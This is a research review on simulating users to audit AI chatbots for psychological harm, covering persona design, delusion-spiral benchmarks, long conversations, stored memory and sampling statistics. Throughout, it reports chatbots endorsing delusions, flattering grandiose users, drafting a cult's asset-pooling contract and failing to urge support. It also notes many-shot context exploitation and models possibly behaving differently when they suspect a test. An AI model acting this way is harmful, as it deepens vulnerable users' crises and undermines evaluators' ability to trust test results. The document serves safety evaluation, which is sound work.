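Most simulators are assistants that a tester has told to act like users. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) argues that this is the root of the problem. A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, has learned the habits of a vast number of authors, including rude, vague and impatient ones. Training it to be an assistant narrows this range to a single helpful voice, which is poorly suited to playing a user who answers only half the question.

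Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) report in *Flipping the Dialogue* that models that are better assistants are worse at simulating users. Later results don't fully support this. Among the general-purpose models that Mehri and colleagues tested, two very capable models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, came closest to real users. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's general ability didn't reliably predict how realistic its simulated users were, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Testers can't assume that the newest model will be either the best or the worst simulator.

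The persona is often part of the problem too. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits fit an enormous number of different people. A simulator told to play "a 34-year-old male engineer with a middle income" has to invent everything else, and may invent a different man each time. Those traits also don't determine whether he reads the code he accepts, what he does when the assistant disagrees, or whether anyone else checks his work. For heavy technical users, these details probably matter more than age or income.

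Telling a simulator how its users should behave can help. Seshadri and colleagues found politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of real users' messages. Instructing the simulator to be less polite narrowed the gap between simulated and real users' success rates for some of the groups it had matched worst.

### Ways to make simulated users more realistic

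Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's next message, whereas developers normally train a model to predict the assistant's reply. They used about 344,000 WildChat conversations, and the model bases each prediction on the conversation so far and a general statement of the user's goal. Kang and colleagues suggest a method that needs no new training, in which a base model writes several possible messages and an assistant model picks the most suitable one without rewording it.

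Other researchers keep an ordinary model as the simulator and change the persona. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) replaces descriptions such as "anxious" with levels for eight measurable features, including message length, hedging, politeness and words in capitals. Its anxious simulated customer, for instance, hedges a lot, while its frustrated one blames the company and gives orders.

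Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates personas. They kept the versions that produced the most realistic conversations, as measured by 19 features such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. The resulting personas contain practical instructions, such as answering only one of the assistant's questions at a time.

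Two teams focused on psychological harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) generates 2,160 variations on 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to severe harm, including psychosis and suicide. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 516 published psychotherapy cases and represents each patient as a network of thoughts, feelings and behaviors that affect one another. For example, anxiety may make a patient avoid people, and the isolation may then deepen the anxiety.

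These teams checked very different things.

| Remedy | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on real users' messages (Naous and colleagues) | Conversations by WildChat users it had not seen, and 8,011 from another collection | Predicted people's wording far better than other models; opening messages about as varied as people's |
| Base model with an assistant model choosing (Kang and colleagues) | Real messages from five collections of conversations | The best overall mix of accuracy and variety among the methods they tried |
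| Measurable style (Konnelly and colleagues) | The levels written into the personas | Most models followed them better than ordinary descriptions; no comparison with real customers |
| Evolved personas (Chopra and colleagues) | Real conversations, and the judgment of 16 people who didn't know which users were real | Judged human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the usual simulator |
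| Scenarios from harm cases (Archiwaranguprok and colleagues) | The judgment of one of the authors, who has a background in psychology, on a sample of scenarios | A check that the scenarios were plausible, not that real users write this way |
| Psychological networks (Li and colleagues) | The judgment of 30 mental health professionals and trainees who interviewed the simulated patients | 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity; no comparison with real patients |

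A simulator that does well on one kind of conversation may do poorly on another. UserLM-8b had one of the smallest gaps on writing tasks in the WildChat comparison (0.411), though its training data overlapped with the test. But it scored only 62.0 on the customer service index, well below many ordinary models. Another specially trained simulator, humanlm-opinion, practically tied with the best models on coding but had one of the lowest customer service scores (46.9).

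A simulated user can be harder for an assistant to help without being more realistic. When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and math conversations, the success rate of a GPT-4o assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. That is plausible because UserLM-8b closely matches people's wording, but a simulator that explained its task badly would also lower the success rate. To find out which figure is more realistic, researchers would have to have people do the same tasks with the same assistant.

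The evolved personas come closest to a remedy for technical users, because Chopra and colleagues compared some of them with 1,449 real conversations between developers and coding agents. On an index of similar behavior, the usual simulator scored 41.8, the evolved personas 60.2 and real developers 75.9. The score for how users give information barely improved, from 56.6 to 58.1, while real developers scored 92.9. The blinded judges saw only shopping conversations, so their verdict doesn't show that the simulated developers would pass for real ones.

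This method can also overfit to the measure used to select personas. The researchers selected them partly by how human they looked to an automatic classifier. In a test based on WildChat, the evolved personas scored 0.990 with that classifier and real people scored 0.989. However, the personas still behaved quite differently from people, scoring 49.7 on the index of similar behavior compared with 81.4 for people.

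In live chats, an agent trained partly on conversations with evolved personas completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only with the usual simulator. There were 239 chats in all, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

To simulate heavy technical users, I would start with personas drawn from real developers' conversations and add the psychological risk separately. Li and colleagues' simulated patients may be convincing in an interview, but they learned to talk to a therapist who asks about symptoms, and a programmer who hasn't slept is more likely to paste in an error message than to mention the lack of sleep. Mixing simulators could also widen the range of behavior. When Mehri and colleagues randomly chose either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 to simulate the user in each coding conversation, the gap fell from 0.246 to 0.226.

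### Audits with simulated vulnerable users

The most thorough audit of this kind is *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists helped write 30 user profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a distorted belief, help with a risky plan or an exclusive bond with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

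A second model rated how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, from 1 to 10. Ratings were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average rating, at 1.02, GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Since Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, the researchers repeated its audit with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest.

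The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy users who wanted the same six things, and the chatbots behaved significantly better with them. This is direct evidence that testing only typical users can miss a problem. A developer who had simulated only the healthy users would have overestimated how safe these chatbots were for people with psychosis or mania.

The description "clinically validated" fits some parts of the audit better than others. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 exchanges and found 80% of the simulated users' messages broadly plausible or apparently genuine. Their ratings of the chatbots' replies had a correlation of 0.49 with the automatic ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and only 0.41 with one another. The automatic ratings therefore matched a doctor's about as well as another doctor's would, but the doctors didn't agree very closely on what was concerning.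 Only ten of the 27 gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist among the authors also scored a third of the conversations, with fairly strong agreement (0.73).

Nobody compared the simulated users with real patients' conversations or checked whether the replies would have harmed anyone. The researchers also told the simulator to steer the chatbot toward a failure, so the results can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. They tested the models without the safety filters, instructions and stored memory that companies add to their products.

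The simulations built from 18 harm cases produced worse results. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested four models, and GPT-5-mini classified 37% of the almost 140,000 replies as making the user's situation worse. That figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because every scenario came from a case that had ended badly. The researchers wrote the user's messages in advance to follow the stages of an illness, so the user got worse however good the assistant's advice was. The test can show how an assistant responds to someone in decline, but not whether a good reply would have stopped the decline.

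Li and colleagues ran a smaller audit with 42 simulated users in prolonged conversations. GPT-4o had the highest average risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. The researchers say these results depend on how valid the simulated users are, which they have not yet tested against real people.

### What the judge knows about the user

The same reply can be helpful to one person and dangerous to another. If someone asks how to stay alert until six in the morning, tips about bright light and coffee are reasonable for a nurse on a night shift. The same tips could make things much worse for the man with the theory of gravity, who hasn't slept properly for three weeks. A judge who saw only the question and the answer would give the reply the same score in both cases.

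Testers have made different choices about how much the judge sees.

| Test | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, doctors | One message and the reply, without the user's vulnerability or aim |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, automatic scores for each exchange | One message and the reply |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, automatic scores for the conversation | The whole conversation |
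| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | The user's scenario and the current exchange, but not the earlier conversation |
| Deng and colleagues, scores for meeting the user's needs | The conversation, with each need counted only after the user had expressed it |

Weilnhammer and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether context matters. The average score of a conversation's separate exchanges correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, so both methods ranked conversations in much the same order. But the correlation could be just as high if full context made every reply look two points worse, and many more replies would then count as harmful. The two sets of scores also came from different models, and the researchers leave the effect of earlier context on each rating to future work.

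These simulated users also made their troubles fairly obvious, because they were instructed to reason in line with their symptoms. Someone who asks only for another version of a paper might reveal nothing in a single message, so giving the judge context is likely to make a larger difference in that case.

None of these teams had the same reply scored both with and without the user's circumstances. A tester could do this cheaply by giving each reply to three groups of judges. The first would see only the last exchange, the second the whole conversation, and the third the conversation and the persona. If the second group rated a reply more dangerous than the first did, the assistant had warning signs in the conversation that a judge of single replies would miss. If only the third group objected, the reply was risky for this user but the assistant had no way of knowing. A developer could address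 missed warning signs by training the model to pay more attention to the conversation. Risks that only the persona reveals might require the assistant to ask about the user's circumstances.

### The case for simple personas

Detailed personas are not always worth the effort. A one-line persona takes a minute to write, and a tester can run it against every new version of a model and compare the results. It also contains no one's private information. A persona built from a real case might let someone recognize the patient, and even published cases can be hard to reuse. Li and colleagues are still waiting for a journal's permission to release the profiles they derived from its case reports.

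Real conversations may also include too few of the users who matter most. Sharma and colleagues found that about 1 in 1,300 of the Claude conversations they studied had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 would include about four, perhaps none of them from a heavy technical user. A simulator trained on such a sample would mostly learn to imitate the other users. Hostile users may be just as rare in the data, especially those who use a new trick to get around an assistant's safeguards. A tester can invent hostile users, and can also push a simulated person toward a crisis, which would be unethical with a real one.

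Simple personas are also useful as controls. The neutral user in PersonaChatBench and the healthy users in the mental health audit help show how much of a result is due to the persona. A tester could give the gravity theorist a job, a night's sleep and a skeptical colleague, leave his theory unchanged, and see whether the assistant treats him differently.

A tester who believes that people in trouble talk about their feelings will write users who do so, and the assistant will pass the test by recognizing those feelings. Real records are the best protection against this mistake, even if the tester uses them only to check how the invented user writes.

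### The missing heavy technical user

None of these tests deliberately combines heavy technical use with a risk of psychological harm.

| Test | Technical users | Psychological risk | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Yes, developers with different preferences | Not scored | Not a feature of the test |
| Chopra and colleagues | Yes, checked against real developers' conversations | Not scored | Not a feature of the test |
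| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Not a category | Yes, five vulnerabilities | Not a category |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Not a category; the researchers varied age, gender and income | Yes, six conditions | In the addiction scenarios, which begin with excessive use |
| Li and colleagues | Not a category | Yes, from psychotherapy cases | Prolonged conversations, but not for technical work |

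Some of the thousands of generated scenarios may involve a programmer, but because nobody varied technical use systematically, the results can't show whether assistants treat such a user differently. In PersonaChatBench, a developer's conversation gets a high task score if the code passes its tests, whether or not the developer mentioned that he hadn't slept since Sunday.

A tester could build the missing user largely from existing material. The mania profile in the mental health audit already combines high confidence, urgency, little sleep and ever larger goals. The tester could model the writing style on the developers' conversations that Chopra and colleagues used, and the course of events on published cases of delusional spirals that involved a pseudoscientific theory. People who know such cases could then judge whether the simulated user is realistic, ideally after comparing its conversations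 with real logs that the users or their families have agreed to share.

The tester would then need four versions of this user, to separate the effect of technical work from the effect of the risk.

| | At psychological risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requests | Works on his theory all night and has told nobody | Works on the same theory by day with a skeptical colleague |
| Everyday requests | Plans a sudden move abroad all night and has told nobody | Plans the same move by day with his family |

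If the assistant expressed concern to the man planning his move but kept fixing code for the man with the theory, technical requests would seem to make it less likely to respond to signs of risk. If it missed the risk in both conversations, the problem would be more general. For a fair comparison, both men would have to reveal the same amount about their sleep and isolation.

Simulation is much less useful for studying over-trust. A simulated programmer overlooks a dangerous error because her persona specifies it or because the model playing her misses it, so the test can't measure how often real programmers would. It can show what the assistant does with a user who approves everything. For example, the assistant might point out that a change affects customer data, or split a large change into parts that she could read. Finding out whether real programmers would then read those parts requires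 an experiment with people.

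## Testing long conversations and stored memory

Simulated users usually talk to an assistant that has no information about them. A programmer's assistant may respond differently, even if the model is the same, because it works from a day's worth of her code and its own earlier answers, and perhaps from notes it saved last month.

### What a heavy user's assistant works from

Suppose the man with the new theory of gravity asks for version 15. His request is one line long, but the model also receives the conversation so far, in which the assistant has improved 14 versions without asking whether the theory was worth improving. Stored memory may add a note that he is a researcher close to a breakthrough. He may also have written custom instructions, such as "be brief and skip the disclaimers", which the software adds to every conversation. All of this can make the model more likely to improve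 the theory again without questioning it.

Models tend to continue the patterns in the text they receive, which is how an assistant picks up a programmer's naming style without instructions. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, point out that attackers exploit the same tendency. The more examples of a forbidden behavior they put in the context window, the more likely the model is to reproduce it. A man with a delusion may fill his conversation with examples of agreement in much the same way, without intending to. This was hardly possible with the original ChatGPT, which could take in only about 3,000 words. Some models now accept more than a million tokens (words or parts of words).

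A long history can also help. If a user wrote on Sunday that he hadn't slept since Friday, an assistant that still has that message has a reason for concern that an assistant without it would lack.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

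### Scripted conversations

The simplest way to test a model over more than one message is to write the user's side in advance. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, wrote 16 conversations with 12 user messages each and sent them to eight models. The user starts out lonely, curious or anxious, develops a delusion and finally asks for help with a harmful plan based on it. A judge model scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion and helped with the plan, and whether it urged the user to get support. The assistant never urged the user to get support in 51 of the 128 conversations.

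Each conversation had two versions. In one, the user stated the delusion and the plan openly, and in the other, the user hid them behind plausible requests.

| Average score | Open | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the delusion (0–2) | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Helping with the plan (0–2) | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Replies that urged the user to get support, out of six | 2.89 | 1.55 |

The disguised versions are probably closer to how a technical user would write. In one, a user who is in effect founding a cult asks how communities keep their members committed, then requests a membership agreement that requires members to pool their assets. The assistant wrote it, and every model did badly on this scenario. A request for a contract looks like office work, just as a request for version 15 looks like physics. The models also confirmed delusions of grandeur or of a special mission more readily (1.13) than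 romantic ones (0.74), so users like the gravity theorist may be at greater risk.

This test can't show whether the length of a conversation affects a model's answers, because the user's messages also become more extreme as the conversation goes on. If a model answers the twelfth message worse than the fifth, the cause could be the longer history or the more extreme message.

### The same question with and without a history

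Nicholls and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping the question the same and changing what came before it. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 on ChatGPT. By the end, Lee believed that reality was a computer simulation he could edit, and the chatbot had encouraged him.

The researchers then gave five other models 12 test prompts, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Each model received every prompt three times: with no history, after the first 50 turns and after all 116. The software presented the old chatbot's replies as the new model's own. Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 for several risky and protective behaviors, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a risk score and a safety score.

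| Model and score | No history | After 50 turns | After 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, risk | 0.90 | about 1.7 | 2.08 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, safety | 1.71 | 2.71 | about 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |

The approximate scores are calculated from the models' published averages. The last column appears to include three extra prompts that made sense only after the full story, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the significance tests used only the 12 common prompts, and the changes were statistically significant: GPT-4o and Gemini became riskier with more history, while GPT-5.2 and Claude became safer. The fifth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was already risky with no history (1.65).

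GPT-5.2 and Claude used the history as evidence about Lee. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated his claims as metaphor or philosophy. Later in the conversation, it quoted his statement that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was certain of, and called this a red flag. Claude often stopped, admitted that it had encouraged him, and urged him to call someone.

Gemini tried to limit the damage while accepting Lee's delusion. It told him to keep taking his medication, saying this would help him catalogue glitches in the simulation. An assistant would make the same mistake if it told the gravity theorist to sleep so that version 15 would turn out better.

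The study used a single story and, with few exceptions, one reply per model for each prompt and history. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticizes it for not making AI an object of the delusion. This criticism seems only partly fair, since Lee's chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious by the end.

Nobody tested an equally long but ordinary conversation, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the length and how much from the delusional content. This is a more serious gap for judging heavy use. The history was also short relative to current models' context windows. Its 30,000 tokens would fill 15% of Claude Opus 4.5's window and 3% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

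### Replaying real conversations

Lee was an invented user, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used messages from people who had experienced delusions. It took 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from the chat logs of 18 of the 19 people studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

To test a new model, the researchers gave it a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. A judge model checked that reply for one behavior from a list of 16, such as endorsing a delusion. The software then replaced the new reply with the original chatbot's and moved on to the user's next message.

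Moore and colleagues tested 16 models this way, two of them at more than one level of reasoning. The table shows how often some of the models displayed three of the behaviors.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Attributed grand significance | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
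| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 70.0% |

The original chatbots are not a fair baseline, because the researchers chose excerpts in which those chatbots had shown the behavior. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. Comparing the new models with one another is more reliable. Newer and larger models were not always better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or claimed a special bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

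For technical users, the column on grand significance matters most. In one excerpt, the user asked for an optimistic valuation of several inventions, including a supposed way to break encryption. A Claude model suggested licensing it to governments, defense contractors and large technology companies.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with more of the original conversation placed before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of these replies may have been to messages that didn't call for a warning. The two figures also come from different sets of conversations, because only long ones had 350 earlier messages to add. People in very long conversations may have been harder to help. This measure used logs from only six people.

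In a broader analysis, delusional replies also became more common as conversations grew longer, rising by about 4 percentage points for every 100 extra messages. Replies that expressed affection or a special bond rose by about 6 points, while replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4. These estimates adjust for how often the original chatbot had already shown the same behavior, so its earlier behavior doesn't fully explain the effect of length. Extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping users cause harm.

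GPT-5.4 got worse with more history, although the slightly older GPT-5.2 had become safer. This may be partly because the two studies tested conversations of different lengths. Nicholls and colleagues compared no history with 50 and 116 turns, while Moore and colleagues started with excerpts of up to 20 messages and added hundreds more. The early messages may give the model the warning signs it needs, and a much longer history may make it overlook them or gradually give in. If so, a developer who tested only short and medium conversations would wrongly conclude that history makes the model safer. Testing the same model at several lengths, from one message to several hundred, would show whether this explanation is right.

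### The recorded user cannot react

Suppose a tester replays the gravity theorist's log with a new model. The original chatbot praised version 14, but the new model replies that the theory fails and that he should show it to a physicist. His next recorded message is still "great, now write the abstract", because he wrote it in response to the original praise. The conversation then continues as if the new model had praised the theory instead of giving him good advice.

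A replay therefore can't show whether he would have listened, argued until the model gave in, or taken the theory to another chatbot. It may also put a model in a situation it would never have created. A cautious assistant might have prevented the spiral in the first week, but the test begins in the third, so replay tests recovery better than prevention. It resembles what happens when a company replaces the model mid-conversation.

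*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used a live simulation, in which the user can react to the assistant. A model played 30 invented users in 16-turn conversations with six assistants. Each user appeared in two versions with the same level of distress, one with a delusion and one without. In the last four turns, the user mentioned self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm someone.

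At that stage, the small model OLMo-3-7B urged users to get support in 37.2% of its replies to those without a delusion and 8.3% of its replies to those with one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so more often when there was a delusion. Even the weak models detected the user's distress but did not act on it. When asked to rate the distress before replying, they nearly always rated it as moderate, the highest level available short of harm.

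Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each reply that accepts a delusional premise makes a later intervention less likely. In conversations involving a delusion, longer runs of such replies were associated with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44). But a weak model may be bad at both rejecting delusional premises and intervening, so the correlation doesn't establish that accepting a premise early makes later intervention less likely.

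Live simulation has the opposite flaw to replay. If two assistants give different first replies, the simulated user answers them differently, and the conversations soon diverge.

| Design | Realism | Cost | Privacy | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Resembles only the first message of a new conversation | Lowest | No real user's messages | Same input every time |
| Scripted exchange | Has a buildup, but the user ignores the replies | Low once someone has written the script | No real user's messages | Same user messages every time |
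| Live simulation | The user reacts, though not always as a person would | A second model for every conversation | Little risk if personas can't identify anyone | Conversations diverge after the first reply |
| Replay of a real log | Real messages and a real history, but no reaction | Modest fees and a lot of human review | Highest risk, even with consent and anonymization | Same history every time |

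A single DelusionEval test of one model cost between $34 and $228 in fees for the model and the judge. Checking excerpts for names and other identifying details was harder to scale because eight researchers had to do it by hand. They could not check the longer histories reliably, so they did not release those histories. Other researchers therefore can't easily repeat the part of the study most relevant to heavy users.

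Identical input can produce different replies. When Nicholls and colleagues repeated one prompt about suicide to Grok five more times, it affirmed the user's suicidal thinking four times and hedged once. Testers should repeat at least the most dangerous prompts.

A tester could combine the two methods by replaying a real log up to a chosen message and letting a simulated user continue from there. Starting from several points in the same log would help show how early a good reply has to come. The simulated user would have to resemble the person in the log, which is hard, but it could respond to the new model's advice.

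Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Moore and colleagues worry that their replacement names, some with professional titles, could have revealed the test to the models. Testers can look for such suspicions in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. But the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

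### Stored memory and the product people use

None of these four studies tested stored memory. They also left out most of what a company adds to a model in its own app, such as instructions and extra safety checks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares models' answers through an API with their answers in the chat interfaces people use, which researchers almost never test.

One result from *Lost in Delusion* suggests that notes about a user could do harm. When four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, wrote a summary of the conversation before each reply, the odds that they would urge the user to get support fell by about 39%. Those odds nearly doubled when the models instead assessed whether the user held delusional beliefs and then wrote themselves advice on how to respond. These notes were written within a single conversation, but the content of a stored note may matter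 in the same way. A model that reads "working on a new theory of gravity" would probably encourage the user to write another version, but it might ask the user a question if the note said "has shown the theory to nobody and is sleeping badly".

OpenAI has built notes of the second kind. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. With the updated system, OpenAI reports these improvements in safe responses on its own difficult test cases:

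| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and at 30% most dangerous conversations would still not get a safe response. The work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the gravity theorist might not get a safety summary until he was in immediate danger.

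OpenAI had earlier claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That figure isn't comparable with DelusionEval's results, because OpenAI used its own cases and its own definition of a good answer. Still, GPT-5.4 is a later model, and its results with 350 extra messages suggest that the problem persists.

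OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In DelusionEval, setting GPT-5.4 to a high level of reasoning reduced delusional replies by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. More reasoning alone may therefore do little for these users.

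### Long technical sessions

The tests with simulated programmers scored only the assistant's work. The tests of delusional conversations scored psychological harm, but none of them included a long technical session. *Lost in Delusion* covers three kinds of delusion: emotional dependence on an AI, a sentient or godlike AI, and a spiritual mission. Lee used the language of computing to document glitches in reality, but he wasn't writing software.

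DelusionEval includes some users with supposed inventions, but its rules for choosing excerpts would remove much of a programmer's session. Moore and colleagues dropped messages produced by tools, along with excerpts that depended on uploaded files. They also preferred excerpts that made sense without the earlier conversation. These choices were sensible, since it isn't fair to test a model on a question about a missing file. But the gravity theorist spends his nights uploading data and pasting in program output, so the test might include his remarks about changing physics and leave out that work.

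A tester could fill this gap by ending several different histories with the same message, such as "nobody at work gets this, quitting tomorrow to finish it, draft the email".

| History before the last message | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant's reply to a new user |
| 400 messages of ordinary debugging | The effect of length |
| 400 messages on the theory, with the assistant raising objections | The effect of the subject |
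| 400 messages on the theory, with the assistant agreeing | The effect of earlier agreement |

If the assistant drafted the email without comment only after the last conversation history, its developer should focus on how it handles its own earlier mistakes. If it also did so after ordinary debugging, long technical work would seem to weaken its caution, which could affect many more programmers.

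The tester could also put one sentence about sleepless nights near the start of each long history and check whether it still affects a reply hundreds of messages later. This part of the test should run in the actual product, with stored memory on, because the software has to trim or summarize older text when a session outgrows the context window. It might keep the equations and drop the sentence about sleep.

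## Deciding how many users of each kind to test

A conversation with 400 messages of history costs far more to test than a single prompt, so developers can't run one for every kind of user. They have to decide how to divide their tests among the programmer with an agent open all day, the retired teacher, and rare users like the man with a theory of gravity.

### How an average hides a concentrated risk

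Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of an assistant's users are heavy users, and that the assistant fails in 2% of test conversations with them and 0.05% with everyone else. The overall failure rate is about 0.07%, or roughly 1 in 1,400. That would look good in a safety report, even though the assistant fails 40 times as often with heavy users as with other users.

If a tester draws 1,000 users in proportion to real use and tests one conversation with each, about 10 will be heavy users. The chance of seeing at least one heavy-user failure is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10), and about half of such tests would find no failures in either group. With 300 heavy users, the chance of seeing at least one heavy-user failure rises to 99.8%, and the expected number is about six.

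*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, though it tested an AI judge rather than an assistant. The judge passed overall on 485 tasks, but on the tasks about following precise instructions, it chose the answer marked as better in only 58 of 154 comparisons.

### Testing more heavy users without biasing the result

Statisticians call the remedy stratified sampling. The tester divides users into groups, chooses how many to test from each, and then combines the results according to each group's share of real users:

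Overall rate = (share of group 1 × its failure rate) + (share of group 2 × its failure rate) + …

In the example, this gives 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.05%, or about 0.07%.

| | Users in proportion | Heavy users over-sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users tested | 10 | 300 |
| Other users tested | 990 | 700 |
| Chance of seeing a heavy-user failure | 18% | 99.8% |
| Expected overall rate without weights | 0.07% | 0.64% |
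| Expected overall rate with weights | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Standard error of the weighted rate | 0.083 points | 0.084 points |

Without weights, over-sampling heavy users makes the assistant look nine times worse than it is. Weighting corrects this. The 300 heavy users stand for only 1% of real users and the other 700 stand for 99%, so a failure with one of the 700 counts about 42 times as much as a failure with a heavy user. Neither design measures the overall rate precisely, but over-sampling gives far more information about heavy users and makes the overall estimate barely less precise.

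The tester has to choose users at random within each group. The groups can be crude, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for a similar method. Badly chosen groups make the method less useful, but they don't bias the overall rate.

Using the wrong weights makes the overall rate wrong. If heavy users actually made up 3% of users, the overall rate would be 0.11%. The weights also have to match the question, so a failure rate across conversations needs each group's share of conversations. If heavy users were 1% of users but had 20% of all conversations, that rate would be 0.44%. The separate rates for each group would be correct in both cases.

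### What a clean result rules out

If n independent tests produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). If the true rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be about 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications.

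*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. The last column of the table uses the size of AdvBench, a commonly used set of 520 harmful requests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Chance that 520 tests show no failure at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
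| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

If a single failure turns up, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate the tester wants to rule out, not on the size of the group. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for both groups in the example, a tester needs to test about 3,000 heavy users and 3,000 others, even though heavy users are 1% of the population. Ten tests with heavy users that find no failures are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

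A clean result also applies only to the kinds of users and requests tested. Three thousand clean conversations with people like the retired teacher don't establish an upper limit on the failure rate for the programmer. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur did not have the data to check this.

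### Why repeated runs are not new users

A tester who writes 30 personas and runs each one 100 times has 3,000 conversations but only 30 users. If the assistant handles those 30 well, it will probably do so again, but the tester learns little about how it would handle other users.

The design effect measures how much information is lost by running the same persona more than once. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per persona and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same persona. A correlation of 0 means two runs of one persona are no more alike than runs of two different personas, and 1 means every run of a persona gives the same result. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent users they are equivalent to.

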